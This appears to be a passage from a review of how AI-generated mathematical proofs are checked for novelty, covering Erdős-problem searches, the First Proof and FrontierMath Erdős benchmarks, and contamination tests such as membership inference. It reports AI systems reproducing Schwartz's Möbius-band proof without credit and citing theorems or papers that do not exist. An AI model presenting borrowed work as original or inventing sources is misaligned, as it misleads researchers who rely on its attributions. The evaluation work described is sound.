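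GPT-6.1 Sol still failed on 13 problems. Some of these failures may have come from trouble writing the Lean proof, though 34 of the 40 problems already had a Lean proof online. The prior results were also about the easiest to find, because all were from 2026 and most of the Erdős problems would have had a discussion page linking to the solution.

The agents solved more problems when the software kept telling them to continue than when they could stop at any time. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 27 instead of 15, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 24 instead of 6. A statement that "the model searched and found nothing" may therefore describe a session that ended after a few minutes.

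The Erdős problems give a rough estimate of how many earlier solutions a real search finds. In October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke's search found earlier solutions to ten problems listed as open. At least six other problems that seem to have been on the list at the time (333, 397, 659, 705, 897 and 1026) also turned out to have earlier solutions. If all six were on the list, the search found at most 10 of 16, or about 63%, and that share will fall if more earlier solutions are found.

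The wording of the request can also matter. After Guruswami and Gopalan learned that Alon had already proved their theorem about codes, they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question. It named Alon's paper and the relevant theorem. Asking this first might have saved them some trouble, though GPT-5 Pro could also have been better at searching than the model they used originally.

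### An automated novelty verdict

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tries to automate the final step of judging the search results. AViD, the experimental pipeline Porto built alone for this, takes a paper's LaTeX source, has a language model translate each theorem into Lean, and then runs a series of checks.

The first is a test for triviality. Lean has tactics, which are commands that try to prove a statement automatically. AViD tries six of them for 10 to 30 seconds each, and if any succeeds, it labels the theorem trivial. In a trial on 24 statements, the tactics proved that $2+2=4$ but not that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, which needs induction. The label depends on how the model wrote the statement in Lean, so the same theorem can be labeled trivial in one version and not in another.

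AViD then searches Lean's library for the theorem. If it finds nothing there, it queries TheoremSearch and Matlas and has a language model label each candidate as equivalent to the theorem, more general, more specific or different. An equivalent candidate means the result is known, while a more general or more specific one goes to a human.

Before this comparison, a date filter removes candidates that appeared after the paper under review. Porto added it after AViD labeled a 2012 paper unoriginal because of one from 2018. The filter works by month for preprints, so it can't determine which of two papers came first if they appeared days apart. AViD also has to exclude the paper under review from the candidates. In an early run, three of seven papers matched their own entries in the index.

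The last check is for a new proof of a known theorem. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the sets of lemmas, theorems and definitions that two Lean proofs use, after removing basic machinery that nearly every proof needs. AViD computes the Jaccard distance

$$d = \frac{|X\cup Y| - |X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|},$$

which is 0 if the proofs use exactly the same premises and 1 if they share none. AViD treats a distance above 0.5 as a different proof. For example, two proofs that $\sqrt2$ is irrational, one using divisibility by primes and the other counting factors of 2, shared 5 of 18 premises. Their distance is $(18-5)/18 \approx 0.72$, so they count as different.

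This measure would be very useful for a case like problem 281, where the AI proof and the old one reach the same result by different routes. However, translation into Lean can distort it. Porto also compared Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes. The ideas are quite different, but both Lean versions called the same library theorem, and the distance was exactly 0.5. Porto tested the measure on only five pairs and didn't use it on real papers, because AViD translated only the papers' statements, not their proofs.

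### Papers withdrawn as duplicates

To test a novelty checker, you need theorems that looked new but weren't. Withdrawn preprints are a natural source, because authors sometimes explain that they have learned of an earlier proof. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, of which 2.5%, or roughly 350, included this explanation.

Porto searched about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics papers for phrases like "result was already known" and found 33 candidates, of which the software could read 26. Only 12 of these named the earlier work. Porto picked five clear duplicates for close study and five ordinary papers for comparison, and AViD produced Lean statements for seven of the ten. Four of the seven were accurately translated duplicates, and AViD didn't detect any of them.

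One of the four papers contained two results. AViD found an earlier source for the first result, which the authors had already credited to someone else. It missed Hardy and Littlewood's proof of the second, from about 1928, which was the reason the authors had withdrawn the paper.

Porto identifies three obstacles that would affect any similar system:

- **A Lean statement can pass Lean's checks without meaning what the paper says.** The first five files were empty, which Lean accepts. After Porto banned empty files, the model defined "congruent number" as simply `True`. Another translation stated only half of an "if and only if" theorem. All three of the ordinary papers that got as far as Lean had faulty translations, so the test says almost nothing about false alarms.
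- **The indexes don't contain the earlier work.** Porto searched both engines for each of the 12 named sources and found none. Most date from before 1991.
- **arXiv removes a paper's source files when the author withdraws it.** Porto checked 25 withdrawn duplicates and couldn't download the source of any. Other researchers therefore can't rebuild the test set unless somebody saved the files in time.

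The second obstacle matters most for judging novelty, because a better judge or similarity measure can't find a paper that isn't in the index. Porto's evidence for it isn't quite conclusive, though. Porto searched for the sources by name, but these engines match descriptions of theorems, and Alexander and colleagues warn that short keyword queries work badly in theirs. Some of the 12 could therefore be in an index without appearing in Porto's searches.

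Withdrawn papers are also an unrepresentative sample of duplicates. They include only cases where somebody recognised the earlier result and the author then withdrew the paper, so duplicates of forgotten results are missing. A checker that did well on withdrawn papers could still do badly on the kind of source that settled many Erdős problems. AViD also compares one statement at a time, so it would have trouble with a case like problem 281, where the answer follows from two theorems in different places.

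### The arithmetic of a failed search

How much should a failed search reassure us? Let $p$ be the probability, before searching, that a prior result exists, and let $r$ be the search's recall. There are two ways to find nothing. Either a prior result exists and the search misses it, with probability $p(1-r)$, or none exists, with probability $1-p$. The probability that a prior result exists after a failed search is therefore

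$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+1-p}.$$

A reasonable starting point for a neglected problem is $p = 0.5$, since people later found prior results for four of the eight correct proofs that Aletheia gave without citing a published solution. Suppose $r = 0.8$. Out of 100 such proofs, 50 have a prior result, and the search finds 40 of them. Of the 60 proofs that still appear new, 10 have a prior result, so the probability that an apparently new proof isn't new is about 0.17. If $p$ is 0.8 instead, the search finds 64 of the 80 prior results. Then 16 of the 36 apparently new proofs aren't new, and the probability is about 0.44.

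| Recall $r$ | Starting from $p = 0.5$ | Starting from $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The value 0.8 is a generous assumption. The first two rows are close to the recall that Alexander and colleagues measured for ChatGPT 5.2 and TheoremSearch. With recall that low, a failed search barely changes the odds. Several searches by a persistent agent should do better, but nobody knows by how much. Measuring $r$ properly would require a list of all the prior results, including those that no one has found.

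Recall also varies with the source. It may be close to 1 for a theorem in the abstract of a recent preprint and close to 0 for a footnote in a scanned book. The prior results that a search misses are therefore mostly obscure ones, which a second search is also likely to miss. If two searches with $r = 0.8$ failed independently, the probability that an earlier result exists would drop from 0.17 to about 0.04. If both miss the same obscure fifth of the literature, the probability stays at 0.17. So when several language models search the same web and find nothing, the "soft certificate" on Bloom's site may be only slightly stronger than if one had searched. A specialist who knows the old books, or a search in another language, would add more evidence.

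The starting probability should also depend on the problem. A lower value, such as $p = 0.2$, makes sense for problem 728 because its intended wording was recent. If KoishiChan's failed search had $r = 0.8$, the chance of an undiscovered prior result would be about 5%. These inputs are guesses, but the result fits Sothanaphan's caution that an earlier solution is still possible.

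## Tests on problems whose answers are unpublished or unknown

When a search finds no earlier answer to a problem, one may still exist. Tests can avoid much of this doubt by using problems that shouldn't have a published answer. Some use problems that a mathematician has solved but not published, and others use problems that nobody is known to have solved.

Both kinds of test respond to a complaint that Tao made in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics, he said, had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarise the four shortcomings he listed:

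- People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what those attempts cost.
- It is unclear how much mathematicians guided the system.
- It is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Fixing a list of problems in advance and running every system on it under the same rules deals with all of these issues except contamination, which depends on how the problems are chosen.

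### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests run by mathematicians and described in the paper *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each contributor supplies a question that came up in their own research and that they have already answered, but whose answer has never appeared online or in a talk. An AI system therefore can't look up or recall the complete answer, and experts can compare its proof with one that a person wrote independently.

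There have been three batches of ten problems, with different rules each time.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of human proof | about 5 pages | up to 8 pages | up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | anyone | First Proof | First Proof |
| Web access | unrestricted | limited, such as fetching papers | search on for three of five systems |
| Grading | no formal grading | 30 referees, one overall verdict per solution | 30 referees, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
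| Best result | no official score | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

For the February batch, the organisers tried roughly 20 candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They kept a question only if the models didn't find an earlier answer that the contributor had missed. They then published ten questions with encrypted answers, and released the answers on 13 February.

The public results are hard to interpret. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models, but nobody could independently check how much human help any system had. In the organisers' own trials of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the contributors judged the best answers to questions 9 and 10 correct or essentially correct. The answers to the other eight were incomplete, wrong or about an easier question.

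### What the February screening missed

Question 1, from Martin Hairer, is whether adding a fixed smooth function to a random field from quantum field theory changes which events have probability zero. It does. Hairer had already posted a note with a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. The full proof was unpublished, but the answer was on the web, so this question didn't meet the project's conditions.

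Question 9, from Joe Kileel, comes from the geometry of $n$ cameras, each described by a $3\times4$ matrix. Taking one row from each of four cameras gives a $4\times4$ matrix, which has a determinant. In the problem, every determinant for cameras $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta$ is multiplied by an unknown number $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$. Kileel asked, roughly, for polynomial equations that don't depend on the cameras and that hold exactly when the numbers $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$ factor as $u_\alpha v_\beta w_\gamma x_\delta$.

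One direction has a short proof. The determinants form a table with a row for each row of each camera ($3n$ in all) and a column for each way of choosing the other three rows ($27n^3$). A determinant is linear in each of its rows, which here have four entries, so the table has rank at most 4 and all its $5\times5$ minors are zero. Multiplying the entries by $u_\alpha v_\beta w_\gamma x_\delta$ only rescales rows and columns, so the minors stay zero. It is harder to show that no other $\lambda$ keeps them all zero.

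Kileel's proof and the best model answer use the same minors but prove the harder part differently. However, a 2024 paper by Kileel and two co-authors contains the same theorem for three indices instead of four. Kileel says a model that found and understood that paper would have a "warm-start". The prompt for this answer included an instruction not to search the web, so any help from the 2024 paper probably came through training.

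Question 10, from Tammy Kolda, asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations when most of the data is missing. The best model answer was faster than Kolda's own and used an insight that Kolda called obvious in hindsight. Kolda then searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in a 2016 paper, which the model hadn't cited. Kolda's solution was unpublished, but a better method was already in print, and the organisers learned of it only because of Kolda's search.

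### Stricter rules in June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful procedure. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only if it kept no data. Before the test, they wrote down what they thought was new in their proofs and how hard the problems were.

In late April the contributors gave the candidate problems to versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. These tests led the organisers to drop two candidates. A model immediately reduced one of them to a result in the literature. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the contributor asked to withdraw the problem.

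None of the screening models solved any of the ten remaining problems. But three of the four systems tested were built on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the contributors couldn't use for screening because it wasn't available without data retention. A stronger model might use a related paper that the screening models had failed to find or interpret.

The four systems were GPT-5.5 Pro by itself and three harnesses, programs that call models many times and check their work. An academic team led from ETH Zürich built ProofCouncil, and teams at UCLA and Princeton built the other two harnesses. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 solutions, and two or three referees graded each one without knowing which system had written it. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one graded "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

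The referees could not rate a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. So a solution that passed has mathematics that is right or needs only small corrections, but it may not credit its sources. ProofCouncil's solutions to six problems passed, and the referees found missing citations in four of them.

### Problem 2 and the paper Möbius band

If you twist a strip of paper of width 1 and length $\beta$ and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz proved in a 2025 paper that $\beta$ must be greater than $\sqrt3$ for a smooth band, settling a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof, he posed a variant in which the strip is divided into triangles with all their corners on its long edges. Each triangle can distort in a way that keeps straight lines straight, but sides along the edge of the strip must get shorter and sides that cross the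 strip must get longer. Schwartz asked for a proof that $\sqrt3$ is still the limit.

Schwartz's theorem about smooth paper doesn't apply to this distorted strip. He wrote beforehand that a system would have to find its own proof or else "recognize that my paper is relevant", understand the proofs and translate them. The translation isn't very difficult, as an outline of the lower bound shows:

1. A topological argument finds two straight segments $A$ and $B$ across the strip whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and don't cross. Name them so that the image of $B$ lies entirely on one side of the line through the image of $A$, as in a letter T.
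2. Let $a$ be the sideways distance between the ends of $A$, so that $A$ has length $\sqrt{1+a^2}$. Cut the band along $A$. Because of the twist, the piece has edges of length $\beta-a$ and $\beta+a$, and in space each edge runs from one end of $A$ to the other, passing through an end of $B$.
3. One edge passes through the end of $B$ nearer to $A$. Since it joins the ends of $A$, it is at least as long as $A$. The other has to go out to the far end of $B$, at least 1 from the line through $A$, and come back. Choosing the sign of $a$ to fit, we get $\beta-a>\sqrt{1+a^2}$ and $\beta+a>\sqrt{5+a^2}$.
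4. So $\beta$ is greater than both $\sqrt{1+a^2}+a$ and $\sqrt{5+a^2}-a$. The former rises with $a$ and the latter falls. They meet at $a=1/\sqrt3$, where both equal $\sqrt3$. Hence $\beta>\sqrt3$.

Step 3 requires only that the edges don't get longer and the crossing segments don't get shorter. Real paper keeps both lengths the same, and Schwartz's triangles change them only in the directions this step allows, so the same comparison works for both.

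ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro all solved the problem by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness also reused the labels. It cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not his, an omission one referee called "pretty shocking". GPT-5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background for a different part of the proof.

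These labels are much better evidence of copying than the Mellin transform in OpenAI's sphere-packing proof, because the choice of those four letters for a Möbius band is arbitrary. We can be fairly sure that ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness used Schwartz's paper, but we can't tell from the labels whether the systems recalled it from training or downloaded it during the test.

Although ProofCouncil adapted part of its solution without credit, another part looks original. Besides the lower bound, the problem requires examples with $\beta$ arbitrarily close to $\sqrt3$. ProofCouncil built these from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

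Closely related results had been published for other problems too. For problem 1, in computability theory, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness produced solutions that resembled published work by Turetsky but didn't cite it. The contributors had spent several days finding their example, but a referee said an expert who knew Turetsky's work and a later paper could have solved the problem in a few hours.

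A general weakness of First Proof's design is that its problems can't be expected to be far from the literature, because mathematicians' unpublished lemmas often extend their own published papers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from what had appeared before. But a problem can still be hard when a similar result has been published. The contributors of problem 10 described their proof as a 2024 argument about groups adapted to von Neumann algebras, and no system reproduced the proof.

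### Problem 5 and a new route

Problem 5 concerns a quantity that varies along an interval, such as the temperature of a rod with both ends held at zero. It spreads out like heat, is disturbed by random noise everywhere, and gets an infinitely concentrated push wherever its value is zero. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. They had already proved that it can't, which took them four to five weeks.

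Before the test, Mattingly wrote that the push was too irregular for the classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probabilities of a random process with and without an added push. The contributors instead proved a weaker long-run property that was enough for the result.

ProofCouncil made a Girsanov argument work. It bounded the total effect of the push using Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, which combines estimates over short time intervals into a bound for the whole period. The push can then be treated as a small disturbance of the equation without the push, which has a known Gaussian distribution as its equilibrium. After any finite time, every event that has probability zero under that Gaussian also has probability zero for the disturbed system. Abouzaid and colleagues note that this result is stronger than the corresponding step in the human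 proof, and that uniqueness follows from it by a classical argument.

All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. The contributors had also used the sewing lemma, but differently, so the novelty seems to be in how ProofCouncil combined known tools. The evidence for this is unusually good, because an expert had recorded in advance that the obvious methods seemed to fail. A similar estimate may still exist in a paper that neither the contributors nor the referees knew.

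Problem 3 shows that a system can find a new result without recognizing related published work. Suppose you have non-negative weights that total 1, and you include each in a sum with probability $p$. For which $p$ is the chance that the sum reaches $p$ always at least $p$? ProofCouncil proved this for $p=2/k$ with $k\geq6$, which appears to be new. But the main tool in its proof was essentially a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, and the system didn't identify the connection. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to cover every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, as the human solution does.

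Systems also cited prior results that don't exist. On problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially the same as the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by the contributor, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such statement. In the February trials, a model invented a paper for question 5. So when a model cites a published answer to a problem, someone needs to check that the paper exists and contains the answer.

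### Higher scores in October

The October batch tested five systems. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, cleared the pass mark for correctness on nine problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own passed seven, a harness called MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, none. Wrong answers could now earn negative marks, and Siege left five problems unanswered.

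Grading attribution separately was a clear improvement. First Proof (2026) reports that the reviewers considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. That is better than in June, but it doesn't show how many of the solutions contain new ideas, because a routine adaptation can also be adequately cited.

ProofCouncil's rise from six problems to nine isn't a reliable measure of progress either, because the problems and rules changed. In June, errors in OpenAI's service also kept it from answering problem 6, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved.

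First Proof publishes the human solutions along with the results, so each batch allows only one clean test. Anyone who uses the same problems later has to rule out that the system has seen the answers.

### Problems that nobody is known to have solved

In October the best system solved nine of the ten problems, and First Proof reports that each of the ten was solved by at least one system. Problems with short proofs may therefore soon be too easy to separate the best systems. Adamczewski and Bloom use open problems instead. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 conjectures covering 65 Erdős problems, which Bloom chose from the 652 then marked open. He looked for problems where a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

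Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. It had the offline library of papers but no network access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none.

These scores date from the benchmark's launch and depend heavily on the budget. With more attempts and more money per attempt, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more conjectures, for a total of five. One was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Adamczewski and Bloom exclude these results from the benchmark score because the attempts didn't follow its rules. Resolving all five took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

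Another of the five is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, that every graph with $n$ vertices and more than $\frac{k-2}{2}n$ edges contains every tree with $k$ vertices, where $k\leq n$. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It works by counting the ways to put the vertices in an order $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and pick a vertex $v_j$ joined to $v_1$. If the graph has $m$ edges, there are $2m$ choices for the pair $(v_1,v_j)$, $n-1$ positions for $v_j$ and $(n-2)!$ orders for the rest, which makes $2m(n-1)!$ in all. An inductive argument shows that if some tree with $k$ vertices is missing from the graph, this count is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. Dividing by $2(n-1)!$ gives $m\leq\frac{k-2}{2}n$, which contradicts the assumption.

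Mathematicians had proved many special cases of this conjecture, and if a full proof this short had already existed, someone would almost certainly have recognised it. So the proof is very likely new, even though its basic technique, counting the same thing in two ways, is standard.

Variety among repeated solutions is evidence that a model isn't reproducing a single memorised proof. In all four attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved problem 126, which is about how few primes can divide the sums $a+b$ of different members of a set of $n$ whole numbers. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the four proofs contain three distinct arguments, which show that the number of primes is at least about $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/2}$. Six disproofs of problem 74 also contain three distinct arguments. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, but that isn't evidence of recall, because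 a model can reason its way to the same argument twice.

### How far to trust the label "open"

FrontierMath Erdős relies on Bloom's choice of 65 problems rather than a random sample of open problems. He had criticised the use of his whole list as a benchmark, and most of the 65 are problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades. By August 2026, people had also spent nearly a year using AI to search for forgotten solutions to the Erdős problems. An overlooked full solution to any of the 65 is therefore unlikely, though Bloom can't rule one out.

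The same assumption would be much riskier for a list that nobody had checked this carefully. In OpenConjecture, later papers had settled some of the conjectures before the models tried them. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) describes its 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics as beyond the expert literature "at the time of curation". The qualification matters because a solution may appear between the choice of problems and the test.

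Other benchmarks of open problems ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a formula. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most research questions don't have this form, and that the required object may not exist. One such benchmark, FrontierMath's Open Problems, has 50 problems, and its makers estimate that 10–40% of them are unsolvable. A Lean benchmark partly avoids this difficulty, because a model can also succeed by proving that the conjecture is false.

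Even when a problem really is open, its solution may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem "may fall to a small tweak of existing methods". They expect experts to need time to work out how GPT-6 Astra's proof of problem 571, the hardest of the five, relates to the substantial earlier work on that question.

In OEIS Open, access to the same offline library made no difference to accuracy, but this doesn't show how much the models relied on earlier work. The library's papers are old enough that the models had probably seen many of them in training, so providing them again may change little, even if the models rely on them heavily. To measure that reliance, you would have to remove the papers from the training data as well.

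Open problems may also be solved later, and newer models may then have seen the solutions in training. Nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one from the literature. Bloom has since posted explanations of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions on his site, and future models may be trained on them. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any conjecture resolved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the ones that remain.

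## Testing what a model already knew

When a prior result turns up, people want to know whether the model had seen it in training. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers use memory probes to test whether a model has seen a given text or result. Researchers built most of these probes to audit benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions. With an AI proof, the question is usually whether the model saw one passage in one paper, such as the 1981 remark that settles Erdős problem 1089, which is much harder to test.

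### Completion probes

The simplest test is to give a model the start of a text and check whether it continues with the original wording. A long, exact continuation of unusual text is close to proof that the model has seen it. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn an argument from a text without being able to reproduce the wording.

Mathematical writing is also fairly predictable. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) blanked out five important terms in the abstract of each of 400 mathematics and physics papers. OpenAI's o4-mini filled in 49.7% of the blanks correctly for papers from before its knowledge cutoff and 49.0% for later ones. If a model can guess about half the blanks in papers it probably hasn't seen, a few correct guesses about the 1981 paper would be very weak evidence that it had seen that paper.

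Another option is to ask the model what it knows. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes giving five models the titles of ten recent papers, without the abstracts, and asking what the papers contained. The researchers don't treat the check as proof that the models were unaware of the papers. The check would work even less well for a single remark, since a model could describe the 1981 paper accurately without knowing the remark in it.

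Models are also unreliable about the limits of their own knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on dated facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but that the model still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters. So a bare "yes, I know this result" is weak evidence that a model knew it. If the model names the right paper and theorem with web search off, that is much better evidence that it had access to the paper, though it might not have used the paper in its proof.

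### Membership inference

Membership inference scores how expected a text is to a model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the average surprise in bits is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The score is 1 bit if the model gives every token a probability of $1/2$, and 3 bits if it gives every token a probability of $1/8$. Training on a text lowers that text's score, so a low score suggests that the text was in the training data.

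But a plainly written proof of a standard kind also gets a low score from a model that has never seen it. To interpret a low score, you need to know how the same model would have scored the proof if it had not been trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original solution by Shokri and colleagues, which was to train imitation models with and without a given record and compare their outputs. Doing this with a frontier model to check one remark would be far too expensive.

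The same paper notes that the signal from an individual text gets weaker as models grow and train on more data for fewer passes. Recent methods therefore combine the scores of all the texts in a dataset. Suppose that training on a text lowers its score by 0.02 bits on average, while scores vary by about 0.5 bits from text to text for other reasons. That variation hides the effect for a single theorem, but averaging over 10,000 independent texts reduces it to about 0.005 bits, which makes the effect easy to see.

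Researchers haven't settled how to evaluate these methods either. In autumn 2026, *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) called for broader benchmarks, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) introduced one that controls for confounders, which are differences between the seen and unseen texts other than whether the model trained on them. For example, if the unseen texts are all newer, a method can appear to detect membership when it only detects age.

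### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to get a real guarantee. The questions in many benchmarks could have appeared in any order. A model that has never seen the benchmark has no reason to prefer the published order, but one that trained on the file may have memorised it. The test compares the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset in its published order with the probabilities of $m$ random shuffles. If $b$ of the shuffles are more likely than the published order, then

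$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

Suppose the published order beats all 99 shuffles. Then $b=0$ and $p = 1/100$. Without contamination, the published order is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it would come first one time in a hundred. If four shuffles had beaten it, $p$ would be $5/100$.

With 99 shuffles, $p$ can't go below $1/100$, however strong the contamination is. Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by cutting the dataset into consecutive blocks and shuffling within each one. They use a t-test to check whether the published order scores above the average shuffle consistently across the blocks. One of their $p$-values was about $2\times10^{-11}$. The simple test would have needed about $10^{11}$ shuffles to reach a value that small.

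To check the test, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The test detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times and sometimes one that appeared only twice. On four public models, it found little evidence of widespread contamination. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) describes using the test on models before and after instruction tuning to find which phase of training introduced a benchmark.

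The test doesn't work on a single theorem, because there is nothing to shuffle. Shuffling the steps of its proof wouldn't help, because any competent model will assign the logical order a higher probability, whether or not it has seen the proof. The test might show that a model had seen a long list containing the theorem, but even a list such as Bloom's catalogue would be a doubtful case, because related problems are often listed together. The test also requires the probabilities the model assigns to a text, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't show.

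### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

If a model does worse on questions from after its knowledge cutoff, it may have memorised some of the earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues show that this comparison depends heavily on how the questions are worded. They used o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems in papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. Across eight models, accuracy on these questions was about 2 percentage points higher after the cutoff. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of such papers, by 4 to 5 points in one set and 1 to 2 in another.

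One of the multi-step questions shows why the drop can disappear, since a good model can work out the answer whether or not it has read the paper. Let $x_0, x_1, \dots$ be a monotone sequence between $-K$ and $K$, and let $g$ be a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The task is to find an upper bound on the first $n$ for which the terms from $x_n$ to $x_{n+g(n)}$ all differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Let $n_0 = 0$ and $n_{k+1} = n_k + g(n_k)$. If the sequence moved by at least $\varepsilon$ between $x_{n_k}$ and $x_{n_{k+1}}$ for every $k$ from $0$ to $M$, it would move by at least $(M+1)\varepsilon$ in total. It can move by at most $2K$, so with $M = \lceil 2K/\varepsilon\rceil$ at least one of these $n_k$ must work, and $n_M$ is a valid bound.

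The lack of a drop doesn't show that the models hadn't seen the papers. Zhang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on 40 papers from that data. They ranked a sample of training documents by their estimated influence on each answer. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Erdős problems are more like the rewritten questions, because they are usually worded differently from the papers that settle them.

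For an individual theorem, the date of the first proof is more useful than the comparison. But a model that can't have memorised a later proof may still have known everything needed to produce one. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how often this happens in fact-checking, using 901 claims published between October and December 2025. They asked each of six models to write a fact-checking article from memory, extracted the evidence, and paired it with the evidence in a professional's article. The score is the total similarity of the best pairing divided by the number of pieces of evidence in the professional's article. If that article has two pieces, and the similarities of their matches are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.7.

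He and colleagues flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed the threshold on three similarity measures. They flagged 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model. The flags are rough, since the two measures based on meaning agreed with human labels only 76% and 82% of the time. All six models were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the claims flagged for them, but the difference was statistically significant for only four.

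In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), He and colleagues classed 122 of 240 false claims about events after a model's cutoff as ones the model could judge from general knowledge. Some of these claims were about old events, such as an English town cancelling its fireworks in 2022 because of a walrus. Others could be judged by combining old facts. One said that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, but he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30. A longer gap after the cutoff did little to prevent this. They flagged 23% of the claims for GPT-4o-Mini, whose cutoff is October 2023, and 17% for GPT-5.2, whose cutoff is August 2025.

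"Contaminated" is a harsh word for some of these cases. Working out that someone will be too young for the Senate takes reasoning, even if it's easy. Problem 281 has the same structure, because its answer follows from two older theorems. A cutoff can rule out recall of a new proof, but it can't measure how much of the result came from the older theorems.

The cutoff may be uncertain. Llama-3.3-70B's stated cutoff is December 2023, ten quarters after its measured knowledge ends. That error is on the safe side for a claim of novelty, but a model can also have trained on later text without being able to answer questions about it. Some developers disclose no cutoff for their models. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested one such model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on claims about recent changes with search turned off. The model judged 53.6% of them correctly, within the range of models with known cutoffs.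 This is reasonable evidence that it did not know the answers in general, but it could still have known any particular one.

### Contamination through live search

A model with live search can find an answer that was never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that every benchmark it examined had some questions with answers on the web, including nearly a quarter of those in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. The paper recommends isolated test environments, private or newly generated questions, and records of each query and page that auditors can inspect. The offline library in FrontierMath Erdős is an example of an isolated environment.

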